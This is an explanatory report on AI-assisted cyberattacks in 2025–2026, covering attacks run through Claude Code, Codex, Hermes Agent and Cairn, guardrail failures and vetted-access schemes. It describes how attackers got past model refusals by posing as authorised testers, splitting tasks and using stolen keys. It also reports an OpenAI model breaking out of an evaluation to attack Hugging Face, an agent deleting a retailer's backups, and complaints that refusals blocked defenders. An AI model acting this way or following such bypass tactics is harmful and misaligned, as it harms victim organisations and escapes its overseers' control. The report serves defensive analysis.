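| Where the problem was | The program on the developer's Windows computer | A hosted service |
| Who was at risk | Users of versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 who signed in to a hostile server | 1.4% of Console users |
| What an attacker could obtain | The developer's access to her own machine | API keys for outside models |
| How OpenCode informed users | No advisory | Email and a public post the next day |
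| What users had to do | Update to 1.18.33 or later | Revoke and replace their keys |

### The distillation claim

In a public post, OpenCode said the breach was "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. OpenCode did not name a suspect or explain how the breach was connected to distillation.

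The claim is plausible, because distillation requires an enormous number of answers and model providers try to block it. Anthropic attributed one campaign of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company MiniMax. Anthropic said in September that the laboratories behind such campaigns get access through fake accounts created with stolen credit cards, login credentials and API keys, according to The Hacker News.

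The reported charges are weak evidence for or against distillation. If each exchange cost one cent, 13 million would cost $130,000, and the $1,700 theft would cover about 1.3% of them. A distiller could combine many stolen keys to cover the rest. But criminals also sell stolen keys to people who want to use a model without paying its provider, and those buyers would run up similar charges. OpenCode was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which can see what the keys' users asked for, so it may have had evidence that it didn't publish.

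The October 17 post described the incident as ongoing. Raad wrote the next day that attackers had been trying continuously for 48 hours to get into OpenCode's systems.

### Refusals during the Hugging Face investigation

After a break-in, investigators have to read the attacker's commands and programs to find out what happened. A language model can get through this material quickly, but a commercial model may refuse because the request looks like an attack.

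In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

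The security team first tried to analyse the attack with a model from a leading American company, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure. Vectra AI, a security company, notes that self-hosting also kept the attacker's data and any credentials in it within Hugging Face.

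OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* dates OpenAI's statement to July 21 and describes a model breaking out of an evaluation. Vectra AI adds that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for that evaluation.

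OpenAI later gave Hugging Face vetted access to models that refuse fewer requests, which it offers to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed much of the attack with GLM 5.2.

### Whether refusals hurt defenders more than attackers

Vectra AI argues that the guardrails "locked out the defenders, not the attacker". The intruder had no usage policy to follow, while the investigators' first choice of model refused to help them. The SANS article says security teams should not assume their tools will work on real attack material. They can test a model in advance on samples from an old incident.

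The Hugging Face case shows little about how refusals affect ordinary attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately loosened the restrictions on its own models. A criminal with a normal account would have faced the same guardrails as the investigators. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that, without safeguards, the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". Anthropic's safeguards pass risky requests to Claude Opus, a less capable model.

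A provider could instead let the model ask what the user is doing and accept a reasonable answer. This would have helped Hugging Face, but attackers can lie. The amateur in BGR's report got past most of Opus's refusals by claiming to do authorised security research. A model that sees only the conversation will either help some liars or turn away some genuine investigators.

Providers can make fewer mistakes by considering the task as well as the user. Explaining what a captured program did is usually less dangerous than writing a new one. An attacker could ask for an explanation of someone else's program in order to copy it, but refusing both kinds of request would prevent a lot of useful defensive work.

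Open-weight models weaken the case for strict refusals, because an attacker can download GLM 5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. When closed models refuse, they mostly deny attackers only the extra ability they have over open-weight ones. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight models were about three months behind closed models in December 2026. Three months can still be valuable in security if defenders get the stronger model first and use it to find and fix flaws.

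A small company could also use an open-weight model in an emergency. At the rates imec paid, servers for GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model, would cost about $436 a day. Finding somebody who can set up the model during an attack would probably be harder than paying for it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets access

With vetted access, the provider checks customers before work begins, so the model depends less on what users say about themselves. OpenAI runs its vetted access scheme through Daybreak, a security programme it started in 2026. In August it divided Daybreak into two levels and announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

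| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Model at launch | OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version customised for security work |
| Safeguards | Adjusted for defensive work | Almost none |
| Typical work | Finding flaws, checking fixes, analysing malware | Testing whether attackers could exploit a new flaw |
| Who can use it | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, through a managed service |

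TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as recommending Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue covers malware analysis, so Hugging Face's investigation would apparently have fitted this level. SiliconANGLE explains that Blue doesn't support testing whether someone could exploit a new flaw, which OpenAI reserves for Red. Such testing helps in deciding what to repair first, but it is also a large part of preparing an attack.

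OpenAI says it considers identity and trust checks, the risk involved, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem when deciding whether to approve an application. Individual applicants must be at least 18 and set up stronger account protection. OpenAI also asks for extended personally identifying information, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*.

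The fourth factor may favour established companies. A security vendor with thousands of customers can easily show that its work helps others, whereas an independent researcher may have little evidence beyond past discoveries. The request for personal information could also put off researchers who work under a pseudonym.

TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by the time OpenAI announced credits for defenders. They included security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. Open-source maintainers can also apply for the credits, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees neither access nor a timeline. A project like OpenCode would therefore do better to apply before a breach than after one. Hugging Face was in an unusual position because OpenAI had a strong reason to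 help a company that its own models had attacked.

Anthropic offers the public Fable, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards, but limits Mythos itself to certain technology companies. BGR does not report how Anthropic chooses those companies.

Outsiders may gain access to a model even if its developer offers it only to companies it trusts. Fortune (2026) reports that a group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day of its debut, and that one member had links to an outside vendor that worked for Anthropic. A thief who stole a vetted security team's login might be able to make requests that the model would refuse from other users, as well as spend the team's credit. This is presumably why OpenAI requires stronger account protection before granting such access.

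## Attacks carried out through Claude Code and Codex

An attacker who would never pass the checks for vetted access can still open an ordinary account or steal one, but the company running the model can examine the requests, refuse them or close the account. Two well-documented cases, one involving a group of spies and the other a beginner, show how well these powers work.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

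In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms "a handful" of break-ins and does not name the victims.

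The operators chose the targets. Claude then did most of the work, from studying each organisation's systems to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and volume of requests but didn't define a unit of work, and the percentage depends on what is counted. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator contributed only about 4% of the working time.

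Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually led to their detection.

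Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It later improved its automated attack detection and began work on a system to give earlier warning. Anthropic did not say when the campaign had started, so outsiders can't tell how long it went undetected.

### Criticism of Anthropic's evidence

Security specialists quickly complained that they could not check Anthropic's report because it included no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Companies that expose an attack normally publish these so that others can search their own systems for them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that the security firm Volexity had included such details a month earlier in a report on another suspected Chinese group that used language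 models.

This objection is fair because readers had to take Anthropic's word for the number of victims, the Chinese connection and the share of the work Claude did. Anthropic did better in its September 2026 threat report, which lists addresses and domains for several other groups.

Some experts also doubted the 80–90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, describes the operation as "a hybrid model" under human direction and thinks conventional scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University suspects that Anthropic overstated the autonomy but finds other details believable, including the low success rate. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, calls the attacks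 themselves trivial and sees the AI's largely independent coordination of them as the novelty.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that other researchers went further, saying that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human help. That objection now looks weaker, because researchers outside Anthropic have since described a campaign in autumn 2026 that mixed DeepSeek with Claude Code, in which agents attacked websites for weeks with little supervision (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*).

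Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had a stake in that argument because it published open-weight models. The attackers had used a closed model, so the campaign would have been a strange argument for restricting open ones.

### An amateur attacker and 14 companies

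The evidence in the second case came from the attacker's own files. In 2026, someone broke into a server and used it to attack other organisations. The server's owner, who knew the malware researchers at OALABS, downloaded the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine and passed it to them.

The attacker had installed Claude Code and Codex on the server, and both programs keep session logs on the computer where they run. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning. Other files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies. The logs gave the researchers direct evidence of what the attacker asked for and what the agents did, which Anthropic's readers had lacked.

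The attacker typed short, vague instructions, and Claude found weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. For each successful break-in, it also drafted a report that estimated what the stolen material was worth, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). In one session, Claude ranked the victims by likely ransom in a document titled "Goldmine". Codex played a smaller part, mainly doing research and reviewing reports.

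The logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that one compromised machine held a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted. The attacker had asked Claude to improve a CV that gave his full name and education. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, based on the CV and his home internet address.

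The attacker stole this copy of Claude Code from a software developer, who had used it for website design on a rented server. Someone compromised that server on February 2, and two weeks later the attacker copied its entire contents to a machine he controlled. His folder held other stolen installations, so he seems to have done this regularly.

### Where the controls worked and where they failed

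Providers can refuse a request, monitor patterns across many requests, close accounts, check identities and block access from whole countries. Each of these controls could have stopped at least one of the two operations.

| Control | Espionage campaign | 14-company case |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The operators posed as security testers | The attacker did the same, and could usually reword a blocked request |
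| Monitoring | Detected the campaign, but too late to prevent every break-in | The owner of a hacked server exposed the attacker |
| Account closure | Anthropic closed accounts over ten days | Had not stopped the attacker by the time the owner found him |
| Identity checks | No report that they played a part | A check on the developer would not have revealed the thief |
| Regional limits | Did not keep the group out, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China | The agents ran on servers elsewhere, which hid the attacker's location |

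OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, or about one per hundred sessions. The true rate for hostile sessions may be somewhat higher, because the copied folder also contained the developer's harmless work. The count also seems to omit some refusals, since VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* lists several requests that Codex turned down, including one to scan live targets without authorisation. Even so, the refusals did not stop the attacks.

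Most of the policy violations came after the break-in was over, when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. His earlier requests fitted his story that he belonged to a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences, but a real red team has no reason to sell what it finds. The refusal that held was to a request for data from the accounts of a private individual and their family. Claude would not accept that an authorised test could target them, according to BGR.

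OALABS doubts that even people can reliably tell a red team's work from a crime, and one of its researchers argues against stricter refusals. Existing refusals had already hindered defenders, as they did at Hugging Face. Claude blocked the OALABS team several times while they were building a program to analyse the attacker's logs. The team also thinks the attacker could have managed with a less restrictive model such as Kimi.

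The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old by June, so newer safeguards might have done better. Anthropic introduced the Cyber Verification Program, an identity check for security work, with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) mentions the program's launch.

Monitoring can detect attacks that refusals fail to stop, because it can connect requests that look innocent separately. This is easier when the attacker is conspicuous, as the espionage group was when it ran operations against many targets at once, faster than any person could. The amateur was less conspicuous, having started with the installation of a developer who had already used it normally for months.

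Anthropic closed 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week, after automated safeguards or investigators identified them. Such closures are therefore routine, but the count doesn't measure how much harm the users had already done.

A provider also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its model. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes a credential-theft operation, exposed in April 2026, in which the attacker's own software carried out more than 900 successful break-ins and Claude Code helped to maintain that software. Much of the maintenance would have looked to Anthropic like a programmer fixing faults. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* acknowledges the same limit in the case of a Russian-speaking group that used ChatGPT to develop hacking tools. The models refused some requests, but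 OpenAI could not verify what the group did outside its service.

Closing an account stops every agent that depends on it, whereas nobody can cut off a downloaded model running on an attacker's own hardware. In the espionage case, Anthropic could also see from the requests which organisations to warn. These are advantages of closed access, but they came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' systems to other teams, who could have carried on without Claude.

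None of these controls requires Claude Code's source to be secret. Anthropic could also apply them to an attacker who used OpenCode with a Claude API key. The amateur's logs would also have survived in any open-source agent that kept similar records.

### How stolen keys and resold access weaken the controls

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal trade in API keys and login credentials. A stolen key lets an attacker use a model for free and helps hide their identity, because the provider logs the requests under the key owner's account.

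Criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. The campaign's software switched between keys, so its requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners.

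Closing accounts is a less precise remedy when attackers use stolen keys. If Anthropic cancels a stolen key, it stops the attacker's requests but also cuts off a paying customer, who may be running a business on it. The attacker can then switch to another key. Identity checks don't help much either, since the key's real owner may have passed them honestly.

Resellers create a similar problem even if they steal nothing. Suppose a reseller serves 500 customers through 20 accounts, so that 25 people share each account. The provider may know only the reseller's name. If the provider closes an account because of one attacker, the 24 other people using it lose access, while the attacker can continue through one of the remaining 19 accounts.

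Such intermediaries also undermine regional limits, because the provider sees the reseller's location instead of the customer's. Anthropic found that people running propaganda campaigns hid their access to Claude behind third-party services, foreign phone numbers and a succession of accounts. The espionage report doesn't explain how the Chinese group obtained its accounts, so it is unclear whether a reseller was involved.

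Some resellers steal from their own customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but secretly passed requests to another company's model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Demand seems strong, since credentials for AI services were the largest category in the haul that iTnews described.

Access limits worked in one important case. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group had stolen working keys from an AI vendor, but every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic also found no cyberattacks using its stronger Fable and Mythos models in the period, though neither had been available for all of it. Attackers gained access to the models Anthropic sold to everyone much more easily.

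### Cases that never become public

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks carried out with coding agents. Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), adds that Anthropic sees only its own models and so probably understates what capable attackers do.

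Security firms find different cases, but they rely on attackers being careless. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, collected prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the group found that attackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models and easily got past the safeguards.

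Talos studied logs from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people mostly use with closed models, so this evidence doesn't establish that attackers prefer closed models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider to report the requests, and may be discovered only after leaving the logs on someone else's server.

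## Attacks carried out with Hermes Agent and Cairn

An attacker who combines an open-source agent with an open-weight model can avoid most of the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI apply. Security companies documented several such attackers in the second half of 2026, mostly because the attackers had left a server open to the internet. The evidence is therefore detailed, but largely limited to attackers who made that mistake.

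### One operator and 460 targets

In July 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, a general-purpose open-source agent from Nous Research. Hermes Agent works in a loop like a coding agent, remembers earlier sessions and can write its own skills. The operator sent the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 believes the operator was independent and had no state backing, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

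Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the agent's autonomous attempts and the operator's manual attacks. None of the autonomous attempts fully compromised an intended target.

Unit 42 recovered one autonomous session, from May 7, and found no human instructions after the initial task. The agent began with a known flaw in an AI application and found 84 copies online. Only one seemed vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten kinds of software and switched to a more popular program with 25,209 copies exposed in China. It sampled about 100 of them and found three running a vulnerable version, but the attack works only if the owner has left part of the program accessible without a login. The agent found no such access on those three or on more than 50 other systems.

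Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That estimate seems high, because the agent checked the versions of only about 40 systems, and ordinary scanning programs have long done such checks quickly. The agent also dropped a failing plan and chose another without asking anyone, which is more unusual.

The operator used manual attacks to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. Those 14 successes are about 3% of the 460 targets, but the operator had deleted one target list before Unit 42 saw the server, so the numbers of successes and targets could both be higher. Andy Piazza, who directs Unit 42's threat intelligence, told IT Brew that the attackers "weren't very successful" overall.

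When ordered to start a file server, Hermes Agent exposed the operation by opening the operator's entire home folder to the internet, including keys, target lists and the agent's own session logs.

### Whether Claude Code and Codex refused

The operator had also set up Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Unit 42 suggests that Western providers' controls "likely limited" the first two and pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. The evidence is much better for Codex than for Claude Code.

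Claude Code's history contained ten entries from three sessions. The entries were connection tests, checks on which model was running and one request to install software. Claude had no reason to refuse any of these, so the history shows only that the operator hardly used the program.

The operator had given Codex full access to the folders used for developing attacks but had limited what it stored locally. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations and could not verify what Codex did, though it noticed that the folders matched the successful attacks. Codex may therefore have helped with some of the attacks that Unit 42 calls manual.

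OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. It said that after repeated attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. This is evidence of refusals, but it comes from OpenAI and doesn't show how many requests the model answered first.

The operator reached Claude Code and Codex through an intermediary, which Unit 42 interprets as an attempt to be harder to trace. The intermediary may also have been a way around the regional limits, since Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, China. The operator used DeepSeek's API directly.

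### A Hermes campaign against a government

Another group had more success with Hermes Agent that month. Tom's Hardware describes a four-day campaign in early July that used a tool built on Hermes and OpenClaw. Up to eight agents worked at once, compromising at least 85 government accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream found the evidence in an online archive of 1,395 files. Dream did not name the government, but a person with knowledge of the incident told the Financial Times it was Taiwan's.

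Dream could not determine which model the agents used, so the case is evidence about open-source harnesses but not about open-weight models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck as saying the agents "invented nothing new". Every confirmed route relied on familiar mistakes in the government's login systems. The Zhuhai operator's agent had looked for similar mistakes and found none, so the targets' settings may explain much of the difference in outcome.

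### How Cairn works

Cairn is an open-source framework for coordinating AI agents. Its developer calls it a general-purpose engine that searches for a path from a starting point to a goal, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. The user supplies the goal. An AI model reviews the facts established so far and chooses one action, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. This repeats until the model decides it has reached the goal, the model runs out of options, or the user stops it.

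A coding agent that fixes a failing test works in much the same way. Codex and Cairn differ mainly in how they keep track of the work. Codex resends one growing conversation, whereas Cairn's agents share their findings on a common board, so several can work on the same job. Some of the jobs described below lasted for days.

Cairn can apparently also use a coding agent as one of its workers. In one campaign, researchers found a component whose name combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that the researchers took this to be Anthropic's harness running DeepSeek's model, though some news stories said the campaign used both companies' models. If the researchers are right, Claude may have taken no part, and Claude's refusals would not have applied.

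Cairn's author wrote on X that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks", according to Reuters. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* reports that Cairn's standard instructions discourage the model from refusing tasks. An honest developer might add such instructions after too many mistaken refusals, but they also make the program more convenient for criminals.

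### The Cairn campaigns

The security company Gambit recovered a server that a thief had used to attack online shops. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign, which began in July. Between September 10 and 15, the thief launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Over the whole campaign, the thief took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies.

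Gambit confirmed many of the agents' claims by examining the stolen data and finding card-stealing code on shops' websites. For the rest, it relied on the agents' logs, and it warns that a few errors are possible. The thief coordinated the campaign with Hermes Agent, looked for weaknesses with Strix, an open-source security testing tool, and broke in with Cairn. Gambit calls the work almost entirely unattended, but the thief typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes, or a few for each target.

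The agents also did damage the thief may not have wanted. At a bicycle retailer, a clean-up routine meant to remove the agents' own working files deleted 180 database tables, including the administrator's backups, according to @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担*.

In October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge reported finding more than 20 Cairn control panels open to the internet, which let him watch attacks in progress. The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, had started on September 25. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and had succeeded with those of over 100 companies. A successful break-in took about 23 hours on average.

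Reuters reviewed the operator's Cairn activity and identified several victims, but could not establish how much data, if any, the operator had taken. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had reached only a separate site with product support information.

Unit 42 described a third campaign in November. In August and September, attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at ten of them. The targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign was intelligence gathering linked to China, and thinks one person or a small team ran it. Help Net Security notes that someone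 had helped the agents by collecting information about one target in advance.

Amazon's threat researchers found another exposed Cairn server, which an operator had used against East Asian universities for about 48 hours from September 8. The agents broke into one university's server, and the operator then directed them to machines on a second university's network. Amazon believes the operator had broken into that network through the same flaw. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that Amazon also links this operation to China with moderate confidence.

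In the latest case, an operator targeted 26 payment and affiliate providers between November 17 and 25, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). The security company SOCRadar found card numbers from three of the providers on the operator's open server, and evidence of access to a fourth. Of the 737,793 cards, 400,250 had not expired. SOCRadar is sure that Strix was used but has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents took the card data.

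### What a successful break-in cost

| Investigation | Evidence | Tried | Entered | Success rate | AI cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit, September 10–15 | Attacker's server and victims' websites | 105 projects | At least 27 companies | About 26% | Roughly $50–120 |
| NorForge, from September 25 | Exposed control panels | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | About 8% | About $50 |
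| Unit 42, August–September | Cairn's records | At least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | At most 53% | – |
| Amazon, from September 8 | Exposed Cairn server | Several university systems | Probably two universities | – | – |
| SOCRadar, November 17–25 | Exposed server | 26 providers | Four processors | About 15% | About $20 |

Fagerland of NorForge estimated that the operator had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each company entered. The second figure is higher because it includes the cost of about eleven failed attempts for every success. NorForge's separate estimates of an average of $5 per task and a success rate of about 10% agree fairly well with these figures.

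The $5,000 is an estimate. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, NorForge had no actual usage data and left out other expenses. The operator also needed servers, for example, and time to make use of the access.

Gambit had better financial records, but its headline figure of $25 per company reflects only the cost of scanning for weaknesses. In the thief's own accounts, 101 scans cost an average of $25.46 each. The thief had spent $7,005.71 on models in the four weeks to August 25, and Gambit estimates a total of $12,000 to $18,000 by mid-September. If spending was even over the last three weeks, the six days from September 10 cost between $1,400 and $3,100, or roughly $50 to $120 for each of the 27 companies.

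The true cost was higher than the $20 in the last row if SOCRadar's estimate of $3 per target covers only the search for weaknesses and not the whole attack.

The success rates are harder to compare than the costs. NorForge's operator tried many shops, while the attackers Unit 42 studied chose a few organisations and returned to some that had resisted. Gambit could examine only 48 of the 105 projects because the thief had deleted the others, so the real rate may be above 26%.

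Even with these doubts, the price is low. At $20 an hour, doing the same work by hand for twenty-three hours on one successful target would cost $460, before counting the failures. A skilled person might need fewer hours but could not work on dozens of sites at once.

In September, Google still called the cost of good models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). That barrier seems low for attackers willing to use a cheap model.

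### Which figures overlap

Adding up the companies in the table could count some twice. Gambit and NorForge both describe a Chinese-speaking operator who used Cairn and the same DeepSeek model against online shops. The dates in the table don't overlap, but the same person could have continued on new servers, and both campaigns could have included the same shop. NorForge also mentions a second hacker, who stole card data and may be the thief Gambit describes.

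The operators that SOCRadar and Gambit described both used Strix and stole cards, but SOCRadar has not linked the activity it found to any known group. The cases from Unit 42 and Amazon appear to be separate, because their targets differ. A different operator went after the 460 targets in the earlier Hermes study, before any of these campaigns began.

NorForge's counts of 1,200 websites and more than 1,100 attack projects cover the same activity, so they shouldn't be added together either. Most other press reports of "over 100 companies" repeat NorForge's findings and don't describe additional attacks.

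### What disappears with the provider

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company can refuse a request, keep a log of it or close the account. The model may still refuse because of its training, but users can remove that training from downloaded weights, and they may not need to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks. Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused the attackers in Unit 42's Cairn case.

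But most of the attackers whose arrangements are known did not go this far. The Hermes operator sent requests to DeepSeek, and Gambit's thief bought access to every model through OpenRouter. Those companies could have refused the requests or closed the accounts, but the thief was still active when Sela published the findings, about two months after the campaign began.

If one host cuts off an attacker, the attacker can use the same open-weight model through another host, though switching would take some time. Running a large model privately is expensive, so many attackers will probably keep using hosts as long as they can.

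Gambit's thief also used a closed model. Sela reports that the thief ran Hermes Agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after newer models had refused the thief's requests. Anthropic can prevent this by retiring Opus 4.6 or applying stricter filters to it, whereas Z.ai cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

When no provider intervenes, investigators have to look for the attacker's servers. Gambit tried to have the thief's servers taken offline, and NorForge asked for the Cairn panels it had found to be removed. Both companies also contacted victims. Taking servers offline can stop a campaign for a while, but the operator can install Cairn again on another machine.

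The exposed panels contained victims' passwords and keys. A scanning program confirmed that 11% of the secrets it found still worked, so other criminals could have used those without running an agent.

### Faster and cheaper, or new in kind

Unit 42 concludes from its Cairn case that AI increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. The agents mostly relied on weak passwords, faulty login checks and old flaws that the victims had not fixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar assessment on November 24. It reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September and called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

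Amazon's case is the best evidence against this view. The agents tried for nearly a day to enter university servers without success. They made 148 attempts against one database over about 16 hours and tried more than 30,000 login combinations elsewhere. They then examined MONAI Label, an open-source program for medical images, and found a flaw that nobody appears to have reported before. They went from studying the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and later took full control of the machine.

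The developers released a corrected version on November 22, more than ten weeks after the operation began, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). Until then, an administrator who had installed every update would still have been vulnerable. Keeping the program off the public internet, as the developers recommend, would have helped.

The flaw was new, but it was a common type of programming mistake, and human researchers regularly find similar ones. The case is therefore consistent with the official view that the methods are familiar. But that view is less reassuring than people often assume, because attackers who can cheaply search for unknown flaws don't have to wait for somebody to publish one.

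Fagerland was also impressed by some of the agents in his study. One group of agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so it searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle fault in it. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, using a dismissive term for amateurs who use other people's attack programs. He had assumed that such agents would need some supervision.

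In early September, Google's analysts had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous process against real targets. On November 16, they declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*. They had found a system that studied software updates, worked out which flaws the updates fixed and attacked websites that had not installed them, with no human involved in those stages. Google still distinguished this from an attack that is autonomous from beginning to end, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

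Dream had already claimed such an attack in August, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. In most of these cases, a person chose the targets or the goal and an agent did nearly everything up to the break-in. A person often then decided what to do with the access.

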